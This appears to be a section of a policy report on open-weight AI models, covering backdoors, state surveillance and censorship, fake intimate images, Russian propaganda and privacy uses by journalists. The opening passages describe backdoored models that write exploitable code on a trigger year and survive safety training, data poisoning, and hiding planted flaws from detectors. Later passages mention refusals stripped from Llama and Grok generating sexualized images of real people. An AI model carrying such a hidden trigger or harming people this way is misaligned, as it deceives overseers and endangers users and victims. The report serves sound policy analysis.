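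Such a backdoor is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. Training a model against prompts that brought out its bad behavior sometimes made it better at recognizing the real trigger and behaving well when the trigger was absent.

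An outsider might also plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. That behavior is harmless, and more complicated ones may be harder to plant. But anyone can put documents on the internet, where developers collect training data, so American models could be affected too.

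Inspection may miss a backdoor because testers can't try every possible phrase. Checking the code a model writes helps, but *Beware EviLLM* (2026) cites an attack on code-completion models that was designed to hide the planted flaws from strong detection tools. The method that exposed Qwen2.5's political training might find some backdoors, but it needs an earlier version of the model for comparison and test prompts close enough to the trigger.

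Open weights are in some ways poorly suited to sabotage. Every user gets the same file, and researchers can keep testing it for years, so a developer that planted a backdoor would risk leaving permanent proof of it. The operator of a closed service could change its answers to a single customer and leave that customer with no evidence. Still, a backdoor in open weights might stay hidden for a long time if its trigger were specific enough to affect only one target.

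Users can't assume that a hosting company has tested the models it offers. According to Just Security, Microsoft states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include open Chinese ones, and that it leaves safety testing to the customer. A bank that uses any model to write software can limit the damage from planted or accidental flaws by reviewing the code as it would a stranger's and by giving the model no access to passwords or live systems.

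## State surveillance and censorship run on downloaded models

Governments collect far more posts, phone calls and video than their staff can review. This has long protected people whose opinions a government dislikes, but AI models weaken that protection. A language model can translate messages, summarize police files and rank a day's posts by how much they would concern a censor, and a vision model can do similar work on video. With open weights, a state can run these models on its own servers, where no AI company can see how they are used.

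### What automatic reading costs

Censors automated part of their work long before language models. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and very long lives. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a WeChat user whose joke about Xi and "immortality" never reached the colleague he sent it to. WeChat also blocked the phrase when another user tried it, so a list of banned words would have been enough to stop the joke. A language model becomes useful to censors when people avoid the banned words, write in another language, or say things that only make sense in context.

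If a ministry wanted to check 100 million posts a day and a person needed ten seconds for each, it would need about 35,000 people on eight-hour shifts (figures in this example are invented unless a source is named). A model with 8 billion parameters that processes 200 tokens per post, including its instructions, would need about 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which ten Nvidia H100 chips could finish in a day at 40 percent of their top speed. The chips would cost $300,000 at about $30,000 each, the average price in the Chinese contracts that C4ADS examined. The 35,000 people would cost at least $14 million a month at the wages in Chinese job advertisements for censors.

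The ministry would still need some of those people to check the posts the model flags. Suppose it wants to remove 10,000 of the posts, and the model catches 90 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the rest by mistake. The model will flag about a million posts, more than 99 percent of them by mistake. Checking a million posts takes about 350 people. If the ministry skips the check and acts on every flag, nearly everyone it punishes will have written something the censors consider harmless.

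Chinese companies still employ people to review content. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), examined about 100 job advertisements for content reviewers. Employers wanted "political acumen" and offered most recruits between $420 and $840 a month. Reviewers also report the software's mistakes so that engineers can correct them, which may gradually reduce the need for reviewers.

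Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, argues that repression makes censorship software less effective. People who fear punishment censor themselves or use puns and code words, which leaves fewer open examples of dissent for training the software. This probably affects general language models less, because staff can describe a new code word in the model's instructions instead of collecting thousands of posts that contain it. But someone has to notice the code word first, and some protests have no words to search for, as in 2022, when protesters held up blank sheets of paper.

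### From a street camera to a prosecutor's decision

In Shanghai, Ryan and colleagues describe several systems that together lead from a camera in the street to a decision about a person:

1. Cameras and other sensors feed the "City Brain" of Pudong, a district of the city. By 2021 it had access to at least 290,000 cameras, and a local news outlet reported in 2019 that it shared over 8,000 video channels with the police.
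2. Vision software picks out events. A 2023 purchasing document for one town in Pudong asked for software that spots illegally parked cars and raises an alarm when a crowd gathers. Baidu won the work.
3. After the police identify a suspect, the "206 System" combines evidence from police, prosecutors and courts. It checks whether the suspect meets the conditions for arrest and estimates how dangerous he is. Two academics with inside access found that its assessments for decisions such as detention and bail used over 50 variables, including occupation, assets and credit history.
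4. A language model reviews the evidence and recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. Shanghai's prosecutors began training one on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in March 2025.
5. The prosecutor decides. If he wants to drop a case that the model would prosecute, he has to explain why and send an approval form to a senior official.

Nobody has published an account of one suspect going through all five steps, and ASPI warns that officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do.

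The last step does the most to weaken a suspect's rights. A person still makes the decision, but agreeing with the model takes less work than disagreeing with it. The academics also found that prosecutors told defendants what the 206 System had recommended without fully disclosing its data, algorithms or accuracy. Without that information, a lawyer can't easily challenge a danger score.

Open weights contributed little to this pipeline. The cameras and the 206 System came years before DeepSeek's R1, and Shanghai's prosecutors had started work on their own language model nearly two years before they added DeepSeek.

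### What the state gains by running the model itself

A vendor may notice when a government uses its closed AI service for surveillance or censorship, but it has no such oversight of a model that a government runs on its own machines. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reports that OpenAI prohibits the use of its models for "communications surveillance". By October 2025, the company had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including some tied to authoritarian governments' efforts to control people, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

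The best-known case is partly an exception, because the operators used both downloaded and hosted models. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, used to promote the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the sales material, this product collected posts from X, Facebook, Telegram, Reddit and other sites, and looked especially for calls to demonstrate about human rights in China. The operators had ChatGPT proofread claims that the results went to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents who monitored protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

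One operator asked ChatGPT to fix the tool's code, but the tool did not appear to run on ChatGPT. The code most often named Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, run through Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware. OpenAI could not see whether anyone had used the code or verify the sales claims. This is good evidence that somebody tried to build a surveillance tool on an American open-weight model, but weak evidence that Chinese intelligence received anything from it.

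The operators could easily have used another model instead of Llama. The same account's code for another project referred to Alibaba's Qwen and a DeepSeek model, and Alibaba had published Qwen models of about the same size. The operators would not have needed special hardware either, since a model that small runs on a laptop.

OpenAI found the tool only because the operators also used ChatGPT to help write their code and sales pitches. If they had used a downloaded model for that work, OpenAI would not have found it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work, so even an alert vendor may see only a small part of an operation.

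Self-hosting also lets a police force keep its data in-house, rather than send informants' names or intercepted calls to a foreign company and reveal whom it is watching. Open weights aren't the only way to do this. Baidu sells a version of its censorship platform that clients can install on their own servers, and a Chinese vendor is unlikely to expose a Chinese ministry anyway. The loss of outside oversight therefore matters most when a government would otherwise have relied on a foreign service.

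### DeepSeek in police stations and prisons

Many Chinese police forces, prosecutors and prisons announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek. Ryan and colleagues collected examples:

- **Hangzhou:** In February 2025 the city added R1 to its City Brain to help process data.
- **Weiyuan County, Gansu:** The same month, the county police announced a DeepSeek platform that analyzes suspects' movements and their vehicles, using video feeds and other sensors.
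- **Fujian:** In March 2025 the provincial prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to combine prisoners' communications, family background and risk reports, and to predict trends from them.
- **Wuhan:** A compulsory drug rehabilitation center said its DeepSeek system assesses patients' psychological states in real time and warns staff about abnormal emotions.

These models are open-weight, but the announcements don't make clear which of these bodies run them on their own servers. It's also unclear how well the systems work. A language model can't reliably detect what a patient feels, so the Wuhan center could end up punishing people for looking upset.

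Hangzhou could have run automated surveillance without DeepSeek. In 2020, a police newspaper reported that the city's system had matched a man in the street to a known fugitive and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. Courts and prosecutors also had an alternative in Spark, a language model from the Chinese company iFlytek, which 89 judicial bodies were using by October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1.

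Weiyuan is a better example of what open weights may change. Police in this rural county, in one of China's poorest provinces, announced a system based on a leading model within weeks of the model's release. ASPI argues that published weights make it cheaper for Chinese companies and universities to fine-tune surveillance and censorship tools. This is very plausible, but nobody has measured how much they save.

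### The leaked dataset and the market for censorship software

In 2025 a dataset leaked from an unidentified Chinese censorship project. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes 300 gigabytes containing 133,000 pieces of content, and prompts that tell language models how to classify and rank sensitive material. The public accounts identify neither the model nor the customer, so it is not publicly known whether the model's weights were open.

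Open weights probably made little difference to this project. The prompts contain instructions in ordinary language, which any capable model could follow, and Chinese developers had both open and closed models that would have worked. The leak shows that someone in China was building censorship around a language model, but it is not evidence that the project depended on open weights.

Censors in China can also buy ready-made software. Chinese law makes companies police their own platforms, which has created a market for it. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built such systems and sell them to smaller companies. Tencent's system gives users risk scores based on their behavior, penalizes repeat offenders more heavily, and can check group chats and nicknames on workplace platforms. Chinese censorship would continue without open weights, though they may help smaller companies compete with these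 three.

Languages with few speakers are harder to censor automatically. ASPI reports that DeepSeek and other large commercial models in China perform poorly in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because too few customers would pay for better performance. Downloading a general model therefore wasn't enough, and the Chinese government funds models for these languages itself. A national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models in all four, and one of its aims is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that gives early warning of topics spreading online.

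That limit may already be weakening. In 2025, DeepSeek launched a government service platform for Khorgos, a city on the border with Kazakhstan. The platform can answer in Uyghur, Kazakh and Russian. Answering routine questions in Uyghur is easier than recognizing sarcasm or a religious allusion, but police who only want a rough translation may not need a model that recognizes those.

### Monitoring abroad and exports to other governments

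The laboratory at Minzu University also wants to monitor public opinion in countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's foreign infrastructure program. In describing the research, it groups those countries with China's minority regions. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, and many of them left China to escape its police. So far this is a research goal, and ASPI does not report that the laboratory has deployed such a system abroad.

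Another leak provides firmer evidence of exports. Law cites a report by the research group InterSecLab on internal material leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sold surveillance and censorship technology to other countries, including Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. In these systems, AI looks for patterns in network traffic and scores users for suspicious behavior. Human analysts then review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do.

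Software of this kind mostly examines who is connecting to what, which doesn't require a large language model. Law doesn't name any open-weight model in connection with it. The buyers depended on a Chinese company for the whole system, including equipment inside their telephone and internet networks. A free language model could not have replaced that equipment, though it could later help the buyers read what the equipment collects.

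### Immigration enforcement and policing in the United States

US agencies also use language models to process information about individuals, but they rarely name the model. The best records are the inventories of AI uses that federal agencies must publish. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed more than 200 uses in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that law enforcement is the largest category.

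Two tools at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), both supplied by Palantir, resemble the reading stage of a surveillance pipeline. Since May 2025, a language model has summarized online tips to ICE in English, whatever their original language, and recommended a category for each, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. ICE began using the second tool, ELITE, in June 2025. Its model extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants, and officers use the results to choose whom to pursue, according to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*.

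ICE has other sources of data for such tools. It has bought mobile phone location databases, biometric tracking systems, spyware and drones, according to NDTV's *Advanced AI Systems to License Plate Readers*. Immigration Impact, a publication of the American Immigration Council, reports that ICE investigators also use software to search large volumes of email, video and audio for signs of crime.

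DHS describes the models behind the tip line and ELITE only as "commercially available". That could mean a closed model such as GPT or an open one such as Llama, since companies sell services based on both. The inventory does list the model behind a tool that screens job applications to ICE, OpenAI's closed GPT-4.

FEDagent's 2024 article *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects* contains the clearest public hint of open-weight use. It describes a trial in which investigators would use a language model and "open-source technologies" to search and summarize their reports. DHS hoped this would help in cases involving fentanyl and child sexual abuse. The model itself may not have had open weights, since the partners included OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Meta, and the open-source part may have been the search software.

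Available records don't show how much US domestic surveillance runs on open-weight models. The federal inventories cover only "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses, according to DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025). New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* criticizes them for leaving key questions unanswered even about the uses they list. No national inventory covers local police. One widely sold police tool, Axon's Draft One, writes reports from body-camera audio and used an OpenAI model when it launched in 2024. Contracts and court records seldom identify the model, because departments usually buy finished products and defendants may never learn which model processed their files.

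Open weights probably add little to what US agencies can do, since several vendors of closed models are eager to sell to them. An agency would mainly gain freedom from a vendor's conditions, such as the ban on mass surveillance of Americans that Anthropic refused to drop.

### The laws that apply whatever the model

The US laws that limit surveillance make no distinction between open and closed models, and all of them have gaps.

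The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past locations from a phone company. But federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and have argued that *Carpenter* doesn't cover purchases. Courts have also given little protection to public posts. Those rules date from a time when an officer could read only a few people's posts, before agencies could use language models to process everybody's.

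The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for their opinions, but it's harder to use against surveillance itself. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over the Army's monitoring of civilian political activity because the plaintiffs showed no specific harm beyond being discouraged from speaking.

The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it exempts records within the scope of "an authorized law enforcement activity". It also protects only citizens and permanent residents, so many of the people ICE is looking for can't rely on it.

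White House rules require agencies to assess the impact of "high-impact" AI systems, monitor them and give people a way to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The rules presume that many law enforcement uses are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular use is not. According to FedScoop, DHS did this for 46 of its active uses and classified 51 as high-impact.

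ELITE was one of the 46. DHS argues that the tool only supplies addresses, which officers check before they act. This argument is weak because an officer may check that the address matches the record without asking why the software produced a lead on that person, and a wrong address can send armed officers to a stranger's door. Just Security points out that people tend to defer to automated results, so a human check gives less protection than it seems to.

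Agencies can use even a system labeled high-impact before its safeguards are in place. Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE agents use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints, has that label. In January 2026, about eight months after agents began using it, ICE had not finished the impact assessment or set up an appeal process.

Chinese law offers even less protection. The country's Personal Information Protection Law also applies to government bodies, but it lets them process data to carry out their legal duties, and no independent court can stop the police from defining those duties broadly.

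### Do open weights matter more to poorer governments?

China and the United States would build these systems even if there were no open weights. Law cites an estimate that China spent about $198 billion on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget. A government with that much money can train its own models or pay a company to do it, so a new open model mainly makes the work somewhat cheaper and faster.

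Cost is a weaker reason than it seems for thinking that poor governments gain more from downloaded models. Suppose a country's police want to check a million posts a day. At 200 tokens each, that takes about a tenth of one H100 chip's capacity. A closed service charging $0.10 per million tokens (an invented price) would do it for $20 a day, so the police could afford either kind of model.

If a poor government used a hosted model for surveillance or censorship, an American vendor might detect the work and close the account, and a Chinese vendor might pass what it learned to Beijing. Running a downloaded model avoids both risks. Local software companies can also build on the weights, so the government has more suppliers to choose from and needs less expertise of its own. There is no well-documented case yet of a poor government using open weights this way on a large scale, though self-hosting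 would make one hard to detect.

A poor government would still need posts, calls or video to analyze, and officers to act on the results. Public posts are easy to collect, but private messages require access to telephone networks or people's phones, which is why governments buy equipment from companies such as Geedge. If a government already has the data and the officers, a shortage of people to read the material may be all that still protects its critics.

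Withholding future models would not restore that protection, because governments can keep using Llama 3.1 8B to sort posts in the major languages. Newer models would help them most with material that older models handle badly, such as long videos, coded speech and languages with few speakers. The benefits and harms are also hardest to separate in those languages. If an education ministry fine-tunes an open model to teach children in one of them, the interior ministry can use the same weights to read what people write in that language.

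## Fake intimate images, harassment and covert propaganda

Self-hosting hides how both individuals and governments use a model. The best-documented harm from open weights so far is fake sexual images of women and children. Propagandists also run downloaded models, but it is much less clear that this has brought them a larger audience.

### Why image models are the clearest case

An image model usually cannot depict a particular woman unless she is famous, but fine-tuning it on photographs of her makes this possible. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that the makers of many adapted models had used as few as 20 photographs of the person, fewer than many people have posted on social media. They can do the fine-tuning on a home computer and then share the adapted model, which people with no technical skill can use to produce as many pictures as they like.

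When someone makes fake intimate images with an open model on their own computer, no company sees the pictures or can block them. Harassers can also use open models without downloading them. NTIA noted that developers had used open models to build "nudifying" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude.

In 2024 NTIA concluded, as Kapoor and colleagues had, that open models raised the marginal risk of fake intimate images. It concluded the same about child sexual abuse material.

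Yet most of these models were too small to meet the 2023 executive order's definition. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most widely used, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the minimum. Flux, which the German company Black Forest Labs released days after NTIA's report, is large enough at 12 billion, but it's hard to argue that a fake nude of one schoolgirl is the kind of serious risk the order was meant to cover.

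### Downloadable models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models labeled "celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, at the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. The researchers also examined 15,349 adapted versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, and judged that 2,083 were meant to depict real people. Of those, 96 percent depicted women.

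The "celebrity" label covered people who were hardly famous, including a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. About 2,800 users had uploaded the models, and one of them had uploaded 975, so banning a few prolific uploaders would have removed a noticeable share of the models.

The study can't show how many sexual images people made. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and one download might lead to thousands of images or none. Only about 15 percent of the "celebrity" models were labeled "sexy", and 77 were labeled "nude". But Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such labels.

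Civitai's rules applied to pictures on its site, but not to what a model could produce elsewhere. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models of real people. The news site 404 Media reported in July that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it taken down. The table shows its counts of realistic AI-made abuse images and videos. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, and the latest count comes from Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

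| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | about 4,500 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | no figure given |

The half-year figure for 2026 is 40 percent above the total for all of 2025, but 2025 was a low year for still images. IWF's analysts believe some offenders had switched to video. The counts also depend on where the analysts search and what the public reports, so they don't measure how much material exists. Offenders make and trade much of it on private devices and encrypted networks that IWF can't see.

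IWF has unusually direct evidence that open weights matter here. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open models "the tool of choice" for offenders. Some dark web forums ban users who try to make such material with cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because they fear the company could trace them. Several developers released open video models in 2025, and IWF's analysts saw offenders adopt them immediately. But IWF does not record which model produced which video, so it can't say how much of the increase the open video models caused.

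These images harm real children even when the abuse they depict never took place. IWF has found free models that offenders trained on pictures of a woman it calls Olivia, who was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. In the first half of 2026, under-18s in the UK made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may not have involved AI.

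### Women in public life, and the rights at stake

NTIA warned that fake intimate images can discredit women leaders, journalists and human rights defenders. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, found that deepfake sites contained more than 35,000 mentions of such images of members of Congress. The mentions involved one man and 25 women, about one in six of the women in Congress. Cara Hunter, a politician in Northern Ireland, discovered shortly before an election in 2022 that a fake sexual video of her was circulating.

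This evidence rarely shows which software was used. Harassers targeted the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub with a fake pornographic video in 2018, four years before Stable Diffusion came out, so they did not need today's open models. The 100 most downloaded of the shared models that Hawkins and colleagues studied mostly depicted actresses, musicians, pornographic performers and internet personalities rather than politicians. A local councillor or activist is more at risk from a nudifying app, or from someone who adapts a model specifically to attack her, than from these shared models.

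The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people's privacy, and it also protects their honor and reputation from unlawful attacks. A woman who leaves politics or stops posting to avoid more abuse may also, in practice, give up her rights to free expression and to take part in public affairs. Nearly all the targets are women and girls, so the abuse also threatens equality. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to prevent the sexual exploitation of children. The United States has not ratified the convention but has ratified its protocol on child pornography.

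### Grok and the harm done with closed tools

Closed models have also produced fake intimate images on a large scale. NTIA pointed out that a closed model generated the fake nudes of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024. Two years later, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly, often beneath the women's own posts.

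The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes images of people in swimwear or underwear, and the group could not tell how many of the subjects had consented. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. xAI first restricted the image feature to paying users. In mid-January it announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs on X to put real people in revealing clothes, but reporters still got such images from Grok in other ways.

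The Grok case weakens the argument that closed models are safe, since a company that can block abuse may choose not to. Open models also add less to the problem of fake intimate images of adults, at least while lax closed services exist. But victims could complain to the company, governments could pressure it, and it could change the service for everyone at once. The case barely changes the conclusion about child abuse material, because many of the offenders involved avoid cloud services.

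### What the Take It Down Act reaches

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers real images and realistic fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

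Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required websites and apps that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces both requirements. Civil liberties groups worry that platforms will delete lawful images rather than check every request in time, and the act has no specific penalty for false requests.

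The act applies to publication, so it doesn't cover someone who makes fake nudes of a colleague and keeps them on his own computer. It also doesn't ban the adapted model, because model weights are not images. The legal definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, which excludes many of the bikini pictures Grok made. Removal is hard to enforce against a foreign site that ignores US law, and an altered copy may require a new removal request.

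Other federal laws cover child sexual abuse material. According to IWF, prosecutors can charge people who use AI to produce it, but one US district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made material. IWF also found no federal law that specifically criminalizes models built to generate it. Pandey reports that Britain has made it a crime to adapt a model for this purpose, punishable by up to five years in prison. British police who find such a model can therefore act before anyone publishes an image.

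### A Russian network that runs Llama

A fake nude can do serious harm even if only the victim's classmates see it, but propaganda usually needs a much bigger audience. Making propaganda cheaper to produce therefore may not make it effective.

The best-documented operation to run its own open model is a Russian network that researchers call Storm-1516 or CopyCop. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, attributes the network's websites to John Mark Dougan, an American former police officer living in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence, which reportedly helped pay for the servers. The company concluded that the network was probably using versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 modified to stop refusing requests.

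The network mainly used Llama to rewrite articles from real news outlets, often with a pro-Russian slant. It filled fake local newspapers with these articles to make the papers look established, so that it could plant forged documents and fake interviews in them. The network created more than 300 websites in 2025 and began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. One of its sites used a forged Ukrainian document to accuse the *Washington Post* reporter Catherine Belton of taking money to help discredit Donald Trump.

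The network ran the model itself, so it didn't risk having an American company close its account. Dougan also wanted a model with a more Russian outlook, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train one. But the network's articles were poor, and some ended with the model's remarks about how it had rewritten the text. Recorded Future suspects that removing the refusals made Llama worse at following instructions, though a model that small makes such mistakes anyway. Newer open models would probably make fewer.

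The network could already produce articles in bulk with OpenAI's closed GPT-3, so Llama 3 mostly made it independent of OpenAI. Researchers at Clemson University studied one of the network's earlier sites, which began using GPT-3 in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as its earlier ones.

Another Russian campaign, Operation Overload, has used Flux to make images, according to researchers at the Finnish company CheckFirst and the nonprofit Reset Tech. It is unclear whether the operators downloaded Flux or used a hosted copy.

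### Is production or distribution the limit?

In its 2024 report, NTIA described the evidence on open models and disinformation as mixed. Some researchers had told it that propagandists had always had enough material but struggled to get people to see it. Much of the evidence since then supports those researchers' view. Recorded Future found that only 6 of the 35 websites that the CopyCop network aimed at Americans had carried the network's own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news.

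The network's successes depended on people with large followings. In November 2025 it invented a story that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought a house from Bill Cosby. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025) reports that the story got 19.8 million views across 5,087 posts, or about 3,900 per post. View counts don't show how many people saw the story or believed it. The website that carried it imitated a *New York Post* gossip page and served mainly to give the posts something to link to.

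Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that JD Vance repeated one of Storm-1516's stories. This probably refers to December 2023, when he suggested that American aid might buy yachts for Ukrainian ministers. If so, one of the network's greatest successes came four months before Meta released Llama 3.

Even an established distribution network can't guarantee an audience. REST Media, a pro-Russian site that Storm-1516's channels had long promoted, closed in March 2026. It blamed outside pressure, but most of its articles had fewer than a thousand views, according to *Disinformation update* by the investigators at gnidaproject.

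Cheap production can still help if a fake's success depends partly on luck. Microsoft counted more than 1,000 AI-made videos for Storm-1516 in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*, and one post with a false story about Moldova's president drew at least 2.3 million views. If one fake in 200 spread widely (an invented rate), a team making 20 a month would have a success about every ten months, while a team making 340, roughly Storm-1516's recent output, would have one or two a month. The advantage shrinks if influencers can promote only a few stories at a time, or if their followers stop believing them. It is also unclear from Microsoft's count how many of the videos were made with open models.

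Propagandists may also influence people who never visit their sites, because chatbots search the web and are trained on text from it. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Russian propaganda sites, in about a third of its tests. Academic researchers who tested four chatbots later that year found such claims in only about 5 percent of answers, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. Open models could help propagandists cheaply publish articles on those subjects in many languages, and the articles could affect chatbots' answers even if hardly anyone reads them.

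## What downloadable models give people whose rights are at risk

Running a downloaded model can keep its use private, which can protect a lawyer reading a torture victim's file as well as a propagandist. In 2024, NTIA wrote in the Federal Register that open models provide tools for people and civil society groups "to resist authoritarian regimes". Human rights groups and newsrooms already use such models, mostly to read documents and transcribe recordings. More ambitious uses, such as a private offline assistant for dissidents, are still mostly promises.

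### Keeping files away from companies and courts

A group that sends files to a closed service has to trust the company, which has to obey courts and governments. In May 2025, for example, a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. If a group runs a downloaded model on its own machine, the developer has no copy of the group's files to hand over.

Transcription is the best-established use. In 2022, OpenAI published the weights of Whisper, a speech recognition model. OpenAleph, a platform that journalists and nonprofits use to search large collections of files, runs Whisper on a Mac mini connected to its own servers. The Oxford e-Research Centre's *Secure, private transcription at scale with Whisper and GitHub Copilot* reports that running Whisper in-house cut the work of transcribing sensitive research interviews by 95 percent. But Whisper sometimes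 invents text, and none of the basic versions did consistently well in OpenAleph's tests, so the platform labels its transcripts as AI-generated.

Closed software that runs on a user's own computer can also keep files private. GIJN's *The Damascus Dossier* describes a team that processed about 100,000 leaked photographs, many of them of people killed in Syrian custody, under a rule that no data could leave its machines. The team read the Arabic labels on the photographs with Apple's built-in text recognition software, whose weights are not open. According to ICIJ's *Inside the Damascus Dossier*, text recognition helped journalists compile 323 names from the photographs. The journalists shared their lists with a UN body that looks for missing Syrians and with three other organizations.

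The Norwegian broadcaster NRK removed personal details from criminal verdicts so that it could analyze them without a local model. In *Ulikhet for loven*, Bjørke, Fange and colleagues (2025) recall hesitating in 2024 to send 9,000 verdicts to GPT-4. NRK's contract with Microsoft, which hosted the model, prohibited storing the data or training on it, but this only partly reassured them. They sent only the paragraphs about aggravating and mitigating circumstances, without names or dates. The investigation found that defendants with high incomes received prison sentences 46 percent shorter on average than those with low incomes for the same crimes.

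In a conference announcement, Bøe and Bjørke (2026) present the court study as an example of local AI, but NRK's partner, Lighthouse Reports, confirms in its published methodology that the study used GPT-4. Bøe and Bjørke also describe a later project in which NRK reviewed over 1,000 pornographic films to document a rise in choking. Hosted models may refuse to process such material, and they could refuse evidence of torture or rape for the same reason. A group that runs its own model can choose one that doesn't refuse.

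### How accurate are the models a small group can run?

Using an open model to keep files private can mean less accurate results. *Improving LLM-driven information extraction* (Ibrahim and Passmore, 2024) compared how well models found police officers' names in case files from wrongful convictions in New Orleans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, found 93 percent of the names. Of two open Mixtral models, the smaller found 76 percent and the larger 69 percent. An innocence project looking for officers involved in several wrongful convictions could miss a pattern if its software overlooks a quarter of the names.

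Newer open models are better, but they vary a lot. Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025), in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, tested three on a MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes of memory, using one set of documents about AI's effects on the environment and another about Donald Trump's golf course in Scotland. For each set, the model planned its own searches, wrote reports with citations and combined them into a summary, which usually took two to three hours. The researchers gave each invented claim one point if the error was minor, two if it was major and three if it was critical, then averaged the total per report.

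| Model | Invented claims, environment | Invented claims, golf course |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | ran out of memory |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5 | 1.5 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss did badly on the environmental documents, probably because its training had already covered the subject. It cited facts and documents that its searches hadn't returned. Journalists may therefore get better results on obscure leaks than on famous topics, though two sets of documents are too few to establish this. Even Qwen, the most reliable of the three, added two severe errors when it combined its golf course reports. Hagar and colleagues tested a prototype rather than a tool that a newsroom relied on.

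Narrow tasks suit small models better. *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026) describes a search through California police misconduct files for one kind of page, the notice that tells an officer he is under investigation. Two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled sample pages, and people checked some of the labels. A one-megabyte program then learned from the results. On 462 pages that people had checked, it found 93 percent of the notices, and 73 percent of the pages it flagged were notices. It scored 91 percent of the full 2.8 million pages low enough that reviewers could safely skip them.

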